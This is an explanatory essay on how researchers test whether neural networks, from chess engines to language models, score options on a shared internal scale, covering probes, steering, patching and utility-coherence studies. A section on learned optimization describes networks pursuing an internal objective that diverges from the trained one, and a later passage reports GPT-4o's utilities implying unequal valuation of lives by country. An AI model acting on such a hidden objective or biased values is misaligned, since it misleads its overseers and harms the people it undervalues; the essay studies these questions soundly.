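# How to tell whether a neural network scores its options on a shared internal scale

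## What it means to score options on one scale

A neural network that chooses among options, such as moves in a game or tasks in a chat, may score every option on one scale and pick the highest. Or it may use a separate learned rule for each kind of option. Both designs can choose well, so telling them apart usually means studying the network's internal computation, as interpretability researchers do. Neuroscientists ask the same question about brains, and call a score that covers every kind of option a common currency.

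A chess network might have to choose between capturing a knight, castling and pushing a pawn. If it works by scoring, it internally computes its percentage chance of winning after each move, such as 62 for the capture, 55 for castling and 31 for the pawn push. It plays the capture because 62 is the largest. If it works by separate heuristics, it has rules such as "take an undefended piece" and "castle when the center is open", plus a habit of putting captures first. It still plays the capture, but it never computes how good castling is on a scale that also applies to the capture.

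A network that chooses a move outputs one number per move, and the move with the largest number is usually chosen. A bundle of separate heuristics can produce the same kind of output, since each rule raises the number for the move it favors. The final numbers are therefore not evidence of a shared scale. The claim to test is that the network first works out how good each option is, in the same terms for all of them, and that the final numbers follow from this.

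Engineers can sometimes settle by design whether a network scores its options on one scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used three methods to train transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to play chess, with the conventional chess engine Stockfish 16 as teacher. The first network receives a position and a move and predicts the win percentage. A short program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The second network receives only a position, so the program runs it on the position after each legal move and plays the move that looks worst for the opponent. The third learns by behavioral cloning, which means copying the teacher's choices. It receives a position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and it is trained only on the move Stockfish rated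 highest.

The comparison is easy to find for the two scoring networks because it happens in the program outside them. The cloned network is the hard case. It learned from choices made by comparing scores, but we can't tell from its moves whether it also learned to score options or learned many good habits that lead to the same moves.

### Scores, values and policies

An *evaluation function* is an internal computation that takes an option or a situation and returns a score that influences the choice. Its scores lie on a *shared scale* if they are directly comparable across options of every type. An option type is a class of options with common surface features, such as captures or pawn moves in chess, or mathematics tasks or fiction tasks for a language model.

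A network could have evaluation functions and still lack a shared scale. Suppose one part of it rates captures from 0 to 100 and another part rates pawn moves from 0 to 100. Each ranks its own moves correctly, but a capture rated 60 is no better than a pawn move rated 40. The network can then choose correctly between two captures, but it can choose wrongly between a capture and a pawn move unless it has also learned how to convert one rating into the other.

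Reinforcement learning, the training of agents through reward, has more exact terms. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, defines them. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick actions, and it often gives each action a probability. The *return* is the total reward over time. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from starting in situation s and following the policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s, whether or not the policy would have taken it, and then following the policy. Given the action values of the best possible policy, the best action is the one with the highest Q.

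In the chess example, suppose a win earns 100 and any other result earns 0. The action values are then 62 for capturing, 55 for castling and 31 for pushing the pawn. If the policy captures 70% of the time, castles 20% and pushes the pawn 10%, the state value is 0.7 × 62 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.1 × 31 = 57.5. This number rates the position but doesn't rank the moves. To choose a move using state values, a network would have to compute one for each of the three resulting positions.

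### Why researchers look for a score

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers, but not most plants, which carry heuristics that evolution selected.

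"Risks from Learned Optimization" draws this distinction because a network that optimizes may have an internal objective different from the one its training rewarded. Its example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that scores places by whether they hold a door and one that scores them by whether they hold something red act alike in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that scores places by redness navigates competently to the furniture.

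Hubinger and colleagues note that any system, even a bottle cap, behaves as if it maximized some objective, because we can always write down an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. An objective that fits a network's choices is therefore little evidence of how the network makes them. A claim that the network searches internally needs direct evidence of the part that scores options.

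A shared scale would support a claim of internal optimization but would not establish it. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes typical search algorithms as generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to narrow the field. A network that scores three moves from a ready-made list has done only the evaluating. Hubinger and colleagues also say they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently.

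Other researchers ask this question because they are interested in what language models prefer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluative representations, such as representing an ice cream as good, from descriptive ones, such as representing it as cold. They consider whether language models have evaluative representations a basic question about the models' agency, with some bearing on whether their welfare matters. The distinction also matters in practice, because if the cold things in an experiment are mostly the good ones, a researcher can mistake a representation of coldness for one of goodness.

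### Tools for looking inside

An *activation* is a number that a network computes on the way from input to output, and the stages of that computation are its *layers*. In a transformer the input is a row of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and squares of the board in some chess networks. Each token has its own list of activations that runs through all the layers, the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe this stream as a shared memory. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. Both read from the stream and add their results to it:

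new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

Because the blocks only add, a researcher can split the final output into contributions from each part. The split is approximate, since most networks also rescale the numbers along the way.

NicholasKees and janus point out that information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers, so an algorithm that scores options several times in succession would need a separately learned copy of its evaluation function for each use. Because this is inefficient, they take seriously the possibility that transformers are just a "giant bag of heuristics". Their argument is weaker when the options sit side by side in the input. A layer applies the same weights to every token, so a single learned evaluation function could score two options in one prompt at the same time.

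Many chess networks also have two output modules on top of one shared body of layers. The models in *Chessformer* (2026), for example, have a value head that predicts whether the game will end in a win, draw or loss, and a policy head that predicts the move.

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. For example, if a network has two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe has weights 20 and 10 and a constant of 12, its prediction is 20 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 12 = 62. The weights define the direction in activation space along which the prediction rises fastest.

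*Steering* means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the network runs. In the example, adding one hundredth of the weights (0.2 and 0.1) raises the probe's reading from 62 to 67. The arithmetic guarantees a rise with any probe, good or bad, so the test is whether the network's choice also changes.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is". If you copy in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", one place at a time, the places where the answer changes from Paris to Rome carry the difference between the two prompts. The method doesn't detect whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *MURANO* (2026), a paper presenting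 software for combining such experiments, explains a narrower version called path patching, which changes only what one chosen part of the network sends to another.

*Ablation* removes something, usually by setting it to zero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ablated one of the 4,096 links between pairs of squares in an attention component of Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine. In one puzzle, this lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

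Sharkey and colleagues warn that interventions can push a network into conditions that never arose in training, and that the network may behave strangely for that reason alone.

### Decodable, used, and used to compare

Three claims about value in a network are easy to confuse, though they differ greatly in strength. Value is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations, and the network *uses* it if changing it changes the output. A shared scale requires a still stronger claim, that the network uses value *to compare options*.

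Being able to decode a property from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it, because a probe finds correlations. NicholasKees and janus discuss probes that read "king safety" from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Such a probe might instead be reading the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety, and there is no obvious way to tell. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the general point to Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and to the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues in 2021. In amnesic probing, researchers remove from the activations whatever a probe reads and then measure the network's behavior. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the task depends on it.

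Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a single network can contain decodable information it doesn't use and also use information that can't be decoded. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes in simple images until it made no mistakes. They then patched activations between its runs on an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed.

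- In the last layers, a probe reads the total count from the tokens that cover an object with over 90% accuracy. Patching those tokens changes nothing.
- In the middle layers, a probe reads the count from the same tokens much less accurately. Yet if the activations of an object that appears in both images go from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer turns from 1 to 2.

The same pattern appeared across 20 image pairs, but only in this one network and on a toy task, so the result doesn't show how common such gaps are. A probe for value may succeed by detecting something the network doesn't use, and its failure is only weak evidence that the network has no score.

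Showing that a network uses value to compare options is harder still, because value has other uses. A chess network could use its estimate of the position to set how cautiously it plays, without comparing moves. Or, given the earlier scores of 62, 55 and 31, it could reject any move below 40 and use heuristics to choose among the rest. Steering the capture's score from 62 down to 30 would then change the network's choice, and an experimenter could truthfully report that value drives choice, even though the network never compares 62 with 55. A better experiment raises castling's score from 55 to 60 and then to 65. A network that compares scores should switch to castling at about 62 (gradually, if its choices are noisy), and that point should stay the same if the capture is replaced by a different type of option with the same score. The network with the cutoff would not respond to the increase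 in castling's score, because castling was already above 40.

Gilg and colleagues require a candidate direction to predict a model's choices, to shift when the model's preferences shift, and to change the model's choices when used for steering. Passing those tests is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it does not by itself rule out something like the cutoff.

A chess network can produce good scores without choosing its moves by them. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela without their usual search, using either the policy network or the value network alone to pick moves. On 10,000 puzzles, AlphaZero's policy network solved 56.1% and its value network solved 82.0%. Leela's networks solved 88.6% and 95.9%, respectively. These gaps would be surprising if the policy network already compared moves using equally good scores. However, the comparison somewhat favors the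 value network, which must run once for every legal move, about 30 times in an average position, while the policy network runs only once.

Sandmann and colleagues examined the mismatch inside Leela. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer already ranks the winning move first but the final output ranks another first. In 97.0% of them, the value head gives a better chance of winning after the winning move than after the move the policy picks. Those values come from separate runs on later positions, so they don't show that the two heads contradict each other. On the puzzle position itself, the value head puts the chance of winning at 21.6% on average, which fits the policy's inferior move. After the winning move, it gives 75.6%.

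Leela evaluates positions well, but the single run that picks a move does not reliably choose the move that its evaluations of later positions would favor. The policy may still compare moves by some other, less accurate score, and the value head's output cannot rule that out. When Leela plays as a full engine, a search program outside the network runs the value head on later positions and compares the results. With enough search, it finds the moves that the policy missed.

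## Stating the rival hypotheses and what each predicts

To test for a shared scale, a researcher has to state what else the network might be doing and where the results would differ. Most proposals, for both brains and networks, are versions of four hypotheses.

A network with a *shared evaluator* scores each option independently of the others, using the same units for every type of option, and picks the one with the highest score. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) calls such theories "value-first". If a value-first chooser prefers a banana to a sandwich, adding crisps to the menu won't change that preference.

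With *separate heuristics*, the network learns a rule for each option type or pairing of types and never converts the results into common units. Such rules can be hard to detect. Hayden (2025) notes in *Compare first, evaluate later* that human heuristics can produce choices almost indistinguishable from optimal ones except in rare edge cases.

A *comparator* compares two options directly and picks one without scoring either. Vlaev and colleagues liken it to a pan balance, which tips toward the heavier item but doesn't show what either weighs. A comparator might store the result for every pair it has encountered, or it might compare the options' features when choosing. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) found signs of feature comparison in monkeys choosing between drinks that differed in sweetness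 and probability of delivery. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region long associated with value, tracked how the attribute the monkey was looking at compared with the same attribute of the other drink.

A network with a *stored ranking* learned the order of the options in training and only looks it up when choosing. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of windmills and toasters: most people know which are larger without ever having compared them. A network can store even less than a ranking. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes an agent that learns a policy directly, with four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Its final weights for the actions may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but those weights don't show that the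 second action is better than the first.

### Four options and one telling pair

Suppose options A1 and A2 belong to one type and are worth 3 and 1, while options B1 and B2 belong to another and are worth 2 and 0. For a language model, the A options might be mathematics tasks and the B options fiction tasks. A shared evaluator orders the four options A1, B1, A2, B2. A network that ranks correctly within each type but always prefers type A orders them A1, A2, B1, B2.

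Four options make six pairs, and the two orders agree on five of them. They differ only on A2 against B1, where the evaluator picks B1 and the rule gives A2. If an experimenter draws pairs at random, a network with no shared scale will still make the same choice as the evaluator five times out of six.

Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing one, although an option that sometimes brings a reward is worth more. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned what to pick in each pair, not what each option was worth. But people would make the same choices if they scored each option relative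 to the average of its own pair, so the result is stronger evidence against a common scale than against scoring.

If a network does pick B1 over A2, that rules out only the crude rule. A network with six memorized verdicts, one per pair, would also get everything right. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, show how to separate memorized verdicts from a ranking. They analyze a simplified model of a neural network that learns which of two items, j and k, ranks higher. Its output has two parts:

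f(j,k) = (r_j − r_k) + t_jk

Here r is an item's rank score and t is a correction specific to the pair. A positive output means the network picks j. Cheng and Lippl prove that the correction is zero for every pair absent from training. Suppose B1's rank score is 0.4 higher than A2's, but training on the opposite answer has left a correction of 0.7. With A2 as j, the output is −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3, and the network picks A2. On a new pair with the same rank difference, the output is −0.4, and the network picks the higher-ranked item. The test should therefore use a pair the network never saw in training, which is hard to guarantee for a language model.

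A network trained only on pairs does not have to become a comparator. In *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, Yang and Maass (2026) trained a single model neuron on neighboring pairs from an ordered list of ten items. After an average of about 94 weight updates, its output ranked all ten correctly. Participants in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* similarly formed stable, self-consistent rankings of all the items after briefly learning 8 of the 28 possible pairs.

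### The revaluation test

A ranking learned in this way gives the same choices as a shared evaluator until an option's value changes. An experimenter can therefore test between them by lowering A1's value from 3 to 1.5, giving the network new information about A1 without showing A1 beside B1. If A1 is a mathematics task, this information might be that the user already has most of the answer.

A shared evaluator rescores A1, so B1 immediately wins, by 2 to 1.5. A stored ranking, a rule that prefers type A, and a comparator that stores verdicts all predict no change. A comparator that weighs features also predicts a reversal, provided that the news concerns a feature it weighs. The other five pairs should stay as they were, so they serve as a control. If A1 now also loses to A2, the news may simply have made the network avoid A1 in general.

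Neuroscientists run a version of this test by letting an animal drink its fill of one juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review, reports that orbitofrontal neurons then respond less to an odor that signals that juice. Another review, *Does the orbitofrontal cortex signal value?* (2011), reports that animals often don't need this region for simple value-based behavior, but seem to need it when they must use information about specific outcomes. A system's familiar choices may therefore be weak evidence of whether it can evaluate.

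One way a stored ranking in a neural network could pass the test by accident is if the new information changes the ranking itself. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, networks learned two lists of four items separately, then saw four trials of a single new pair that linked the end of one list to the start of the other. They could then order pairs drawn from both lists, so the new pair had changed the ranks of items it did not include. If an experimenter retrains a language model on facts about A1, the training may also overwrite A1's stored rank. Putting the information in the prompt avoids this because the weights stay fixed.

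The other way is written reasoning. Russin and colleagues gave networks prompts that contradicted an order they had already learned, such as by reversing the populations of US states. Small transformers that had to answer directly kept to the old order, agreeing with the prompt less often than chance except on neighboring items. Their accuracy recovered once they could reason step by step. Among language models, accuracy on reversed orders rose with more reasoning in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Erasing the direction that encoded the learned rank in the small transformers removed the old order's influence but left accuracy after reasoning largely intact.

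A network can thus have a stored ranking and still override it by reasoning, so a revaluation test should require the network to answer without reasoning first. However, the experiment tested facts, not preferences, and its prompts replaced a whole order instead of changing one item.

Gilg and colleagues came closer to revaluing options. When they told a language model "you adore cheese", its choices shifted toward tasks about cheese, and their probe's readings tracked the shifts with a correlation of about 0.95. If the model had been using a fixed ranking of tasks, its choices would not have shifted. But the instruction states the new preference directly, so the model could have followed a simple rule about cheese. A harder test would be to tell the model a fact about a task and let it work out whether the task had become better or worse.

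Gambles can also reveal a stored ranking because, as Vlaev and colleagues explain, a ranking contains no distances between options. A test could offer a choice between B1 and a coin flip that yields A1 or B2. At the original values, the coin flip is worth 1.5 on average, so B1 is the better choice. If A1 were worth 5, the four options would keep the same order, but the coin flip would be worth 2.5 on average and would be the better choice.

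### What each hypothesis predicts

Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing models at the neural level*, point out that many models of preference make extremely similar predictions about behavior, and they recommend comparing the models on neural data too. Likewise, even if a network's choices fit a single scale perfectly, we couldn't tell from the choices alone whether it uses a shared evaluator or a stored ranking. In the table, "heuristics" means the rule that always prefers type A, and the last column marks where hypotheses make the same prediction.

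| Test | Shared evaluator | Heuristics | Comparator | Stored ranking | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: A2 or B1, a pair absent from training | B1 | A2 | B1 if it weighs features; unreliable if it stores verdicts | B1 | Evaluator, ranking, feature-weighing comparator |
| Choice: A1 or B1, after A1 falls to 1.5 | B1 | A1 | B1 if it weighs features; A1 if it stores verdicts | A1 | Evaluator and feature-weighing comparator; the other three |
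| Probe: one option shown alone | Reads its current value | Reads value within one type | Finds no value | Reads its old rank | Evaluator and ranking, until a value changes |
| Transfer: probe trained on type A, tried on type B | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Evaluator and ranking; heuristics and comparator |
| Intervention: lower A1's internal score from 3, with B1 as the alternative | Switches to B1 at about 2 | Stays with A1 | Has no such score | Switches to B1 when A1 passes below it | Evaluator and ranking |

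The comparator is the hardest to pin down. If value is a sum of attributes, such as sweetness s and probability p, a feature-weighing comparator makes exactly the same choices as an evaluator:

(s_A + p_A) − (s_B + p_B) = (s_A − s_B) + (p_A − p_B)

The left side scores each drink and then compares the scores, while the right side compares the drinks on each attribute and then adds the differences. Both give the same answer, so Perkins and Rich studied mistakes to tell them apart. They showed each attribute as a colored bar, and for some colors a taller bar meant a worse drink. The monkeys made more errors when the two drinks' sweetness bars used opposite codes, and also when their probability bars did. Opposite codes within a single drink did not measurably increase errors, which fits comparison between like attributes.

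A pure comparator has nothing to compare when it sees only one option, so it should not compute a score for that option. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on prompts that contained a single task, and it predicted the model's preferences well. This result counts only somewhat against a pure comparator, because a probe can combine descriptive features into a score that the network itself never computes.

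Changing the menu also tests whether an option has a stable score. Vlaev and colleagues report that people who had to price a 50% chance of winning £200 most often chose £60 when the choices ran from £40 to £70, and £100 when they ran from £90 to £120. A stable score for the gamble would not produce both choices, because a score closer to £60 than to £70 is also closer to £90 than to £100. Consistent choices are weaker evidence for a stable score, because a comparator that always meets the same alternatives will look stable too.

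### An evaluator need not be a separate module

The word "evaluator" suggests a part that a researcher could find and remove. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that transformers probably have no such part for search, partly because a transformer needs a separate copy of any step it repeats. It predicts a messy collection of heuristics instead, like those a chess grandmaster uses with one second to move. It also predicts that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both.

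NicholasKees and janus give two reasons to expect modules. Programmers divide code into functions so that a change in one place doesn't break everything else, and training may favor modular networks for the same reason. A search process that can pursue many goals would also need to take the goal as a separate input. They report no experiment to support either argument. The case against modules is weaker for scoring, because one layer can score several options at once.

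A set of heuristics can even be a shared evaluator. Chess beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, and they may add or subtract something for an exposed king. These are rules of thumb, but a player who combines them into one total and compares moves by it is using a shared scale. Under the separate-heuristics hypothesis, the network computes no such total.

If an evaluator is spread through the network, some of the predictions in the table change. Suppose six parts of the network each contribute 0.5 to A1's score of 3. Removing one part leaves 2.5, which still beats B1, so an experimenter who ablates the parts one at a time sees no change in the choice and may conclude there is no evaluator. Removing three leaves 1.5, so A1 loses to B1 but still beats A2 and B2, as it does after revaluation.

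Probes on a single layer can also miss a distributed score, and NicholasKees and janus warn that a failed probe may rule out only the format it was designed to detect. In one model that Gilg and colleagues studied, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalized best at layer 32. This might mean that evaluation is spread over many layers, or that later layers hold a cleaner record of a choice already made. A distributed score doesn't change the predictions about the telling pair and revaluation, because they depend on the total and not on where the network computes it.

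### Partial scales and conversion rules

Some systems may have several scales. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people do. Their example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has a citation index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10; the other has 40 and 7. Each scale ranks the candidates, but Walasek and Brown hold that nothing determines whether a 22-point lead in citation index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. The university can go by one scale, or count the scales each candidate wins on, which gives a tie here.

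A network could score each type on a separate scale and convert between them. Suppose it scores type B in units ten times smaller, so that B1 gets 20, and a later layer divides type B scores by ten. Its choices then match those of a shared evaluator, including after revaluation. The scale is shared only after the conversion, so a probe trained on type A should misread type B in early layers and read it correctly in later ones. Damaging the conversion should disrupt choices between types but not choices within a type.

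Cruder conversions can reproduce the reversal between A1 and B1. One example is the rule that a type A option with a score above 1.8 beats any type B option, and otherwise loses. This rule correctly picks A1 over B1 and B1 over A2, and it switches to B1 when A1 falls to 1.5. But it also picks B2, which is worth 0, over A2, which is worth 1, and over A1 once A1 has fallen to 1.5, whereas a shared scale picks the type A option in both cases. Raising B1 to 4 with A1 back at 3 would also distinguish the rule from a shared scale, since a shared scale would then pick B1 and the rule would still pick A1.

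## Testing whether the choices fit a single scale

A researcher can test a network's choices without looking at its activations. If the choices come from a shared scale, they should be coherent, meaning they agree with one another in ways economists and psychologists have long checked in people. Researchers have run these checks on language models and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Five checks on a set of choices

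Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the network either prefers one or is indifferent. Prompts that demand the answer "A" or "B" hide failures of completeness, because a network that can't compare two options still has to name one. Researchers usually measure how decisive and repeatable the answers are instead. Adding a small bonus to one option would reveal more, because it can help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Suppose a model wavers between a car and $3,000. If it scores them equally, it should choose $3,100 over the car slightly more often than not, but if it can't compare them, the extra $100 may make no difference.

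Preferences are *transitive* if a network that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If it prefers z to x instead, the three preferences form a cycle. Three options make three pairs, which allow eight combinations of answers, and two of the eight are cycles. A network that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle in one out of four sets of three options. Separate heuristics can also produce cycles, for example if a language model picks fiction over mathematics, code over fiction and mathematics over code. But a rule that always prefers one type of option never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate rules out only some heuristics.

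*Menu invariance* means that an option's score doesn't depend on which other options are offered, so removing an option the network didn't choose shouldn't change its choice. The choice should also stay the same under changes that don't alter the options themselves, such as swapping their order, translating the question or relabeling the answers.

As a last check, a researcher can fit a utility model, which gives each option one number, to the choices on some pairs and test how well it predicts the choices on held-out pairs. This can be a stricter test than transitivity because the model also accounts for how often the network makes each choice.

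### From choice rates to distances

The usual utility model for this purpose goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. A *Thurstonian model* treats each option's score as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The network picks whichever option draws the higher score, so it picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

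Here Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d, so Φ(0) is one half. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The two variances in any pair add up to 1, so the denominator is always 1:

- x over y: Φ(1.0 − 0.4) = Φ(0.6) = 0.73
- y over z: Φ(0.4 − 0) = Φ(0.4) = 0.66
- x over z: Φ(1.0 − 0) = Φ(1.0) = 0.84

An experimenter who had measured only the first two rates could convert them back to distances of 0.6 and 0.4 and add them to predict the third rate. Transitivity requires only that x beat z more than half the time, so a third rate of 0.55 would be transitive but would contradict the model.

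This prediction assumes equal variances. If y had no variance and the other two variances stayed the same, the model would predict 0.76 instead of 0.84 from the same two rates. With all three variances free, the model can fit any third rate above 0.66. A single triad is therefore a weak test, and the model becomes hard to satisfy only when each option appears in many pairs. With 500 options, for example, it has to fit 124,750 pairs using only 1,000 means and variances.

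The same model predicts choices from larger menus. If the network is offered all three options and picks the one with the highest draw, it chooses x 66% of the time, y 24% and z 10%. The share for x is lower than its 73% against y alone, though the scores are the same, so a drop like this does not show that the larger menu changed the scores.

### The evidence for coherent utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted Thurstonian models to the choices of 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. Their 500 options were short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" or "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation." Each prompt presented two options and asked the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which implied state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders. There were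 too many pairs to ask about them all, so an algorithm started with random pairs and then favored those whose options had similar fitted means and had appeared in few comparisons.

Larger models were more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, cycles appeared in less than 1% of sampled triads, compared with 25% for random choice. The Thurstonian model's accuracy on test pairs also rose with model size.

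Mazeika and colleagues also tested the distances between options, which a stored ranking would not include. They measured the models' utilities for gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared them with the average utility of the possible results. The two were closer in larger models. The same was true for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. In 20 small scenarios, the value that larger models gave a starting situation also more closely matched the value of its likely results. This pattern disappeared when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

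They conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. The low cycle rate is strong evidence that the models don't use an unrelated rule for each pair. It is weaker evidence about fine distinctions, because many of the 500 options are far apart. A crude rule that sorts events into disasters, chores and gifts would also rank the kayak above the asteroid.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to a narrower set of options, 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. GPT-5.1 compared each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. Of the sampled triads, 99.78% were transitive, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79% of the observed preferences. But the descriptions came in sets of three, one following a teaching principle, one neutral and one violating the principle, so a model could settle many of the pairs by choosing whichever description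 sounded more like good teaching.

*Utility Engineering* comes closest to a menu test with its open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Their other answers are hard to interpret, because a model may simply have failed to recall the painting with the highest utility.

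A prompt that lists the options avoids that problem, but the order of the list can then affect the model's choices. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that when language models sort lists of recommendations, shuffling the list can change their scores, their pairwise preferences and the final ranking. Making the recommendations more relevant did not necessarily make the preferences stable. A menu test on a language model therefore has to shuffle the options as well as remove some.

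### Order and wording

The order of the options can affect a model's choice even when there are only two. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when a prompt forces it to choose. GPT-4o took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better when choices that flipped with the order were counted as 50–50.

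Another explanation is that the network has a definite preference that its position bias outweighs. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on language models as judges of other models' answers, gives a formula that separates the two:

P(first option wins) = σ(s_first − s_second + b)

Here s is an option's score, b is the judge's bias toward the first position, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose x scores 0.5 higher than y and b is 5. Then x wins 99.6% of the time when it comes first and 1.1% when it comes second. The average is about 50%, which looks like indifference, but without the bias x would win 62% of the time. An order effect therefore doesn't refute a shared scale. Even an answer that always follows position shows only that the difference in scores is small compared with the bias.

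Rewording had little effect in several of the experiments. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and changed little with typing errors, different answer labels or long stretches of unrelated software text. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open-weight models choosing flights, restaurants and products. The most probable choices stayed stable when the prompt or the order changed, and they depended more on the model than on the wording.

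A high correlation across hundreds of options can still hide changes that matter. Mazeika and colleagues calculated "exchange rates" between lives in different countries by fitting a curve for each country, where N is the number of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

From these curves they concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. If a is 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 in b gives an exchange rate of ten to one. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a rewording could produce or remove a difference of that size while barely changing the overall correlation.

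The meaning of the question is also uncertain. It asks which of two observations implies a better state of the world, and a model can answer without treating them as alternatives it must choose between. A prompt that stated what happens to both groups under each answer would better support claims about trading lives.

### Small improvements

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

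They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times, half in each order. A model passes on a ladder and comparison statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never falls as the versions become more desirable. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was only 59.5%. Yet when the models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

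Some of these failures are cycles. For example, a model might pick version 5 over version 4, version 4 over B, and B over version 5. This finding is compatible with the cycle rate below 1%, because triads drawn at random from 500 varied options seldom include two as similar as versions 4 and 5.

The pass rate is strict about dips, since a single one anywhere on the ladder means failure. If dips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each of the six steps would be enough to lower the pass rate to 60%. But the pass rate is also lenient, because flat curves pass, so a model that didn't respond to the improvements at all would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but a statistical test found an upward trend in only 58.0% of its curves. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, passed just 10.1% of the time, but the test found an upward trend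 in 87.4% of its curves.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the complaint about small dips, so they also tested whether a version's place on the ladder helps predict the choices. They fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons, giving it each version's place on the ladder and a number for each outside statement. On the remaining comparisons, they measured how reliably the simple model gave higher probabilities to the cases where the language model chose the ladder's statement. The simple model scored 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the places on the ladder. The choices therefore strongly reflect how good each version is, even though they often put neighboring versions in the wrong order.

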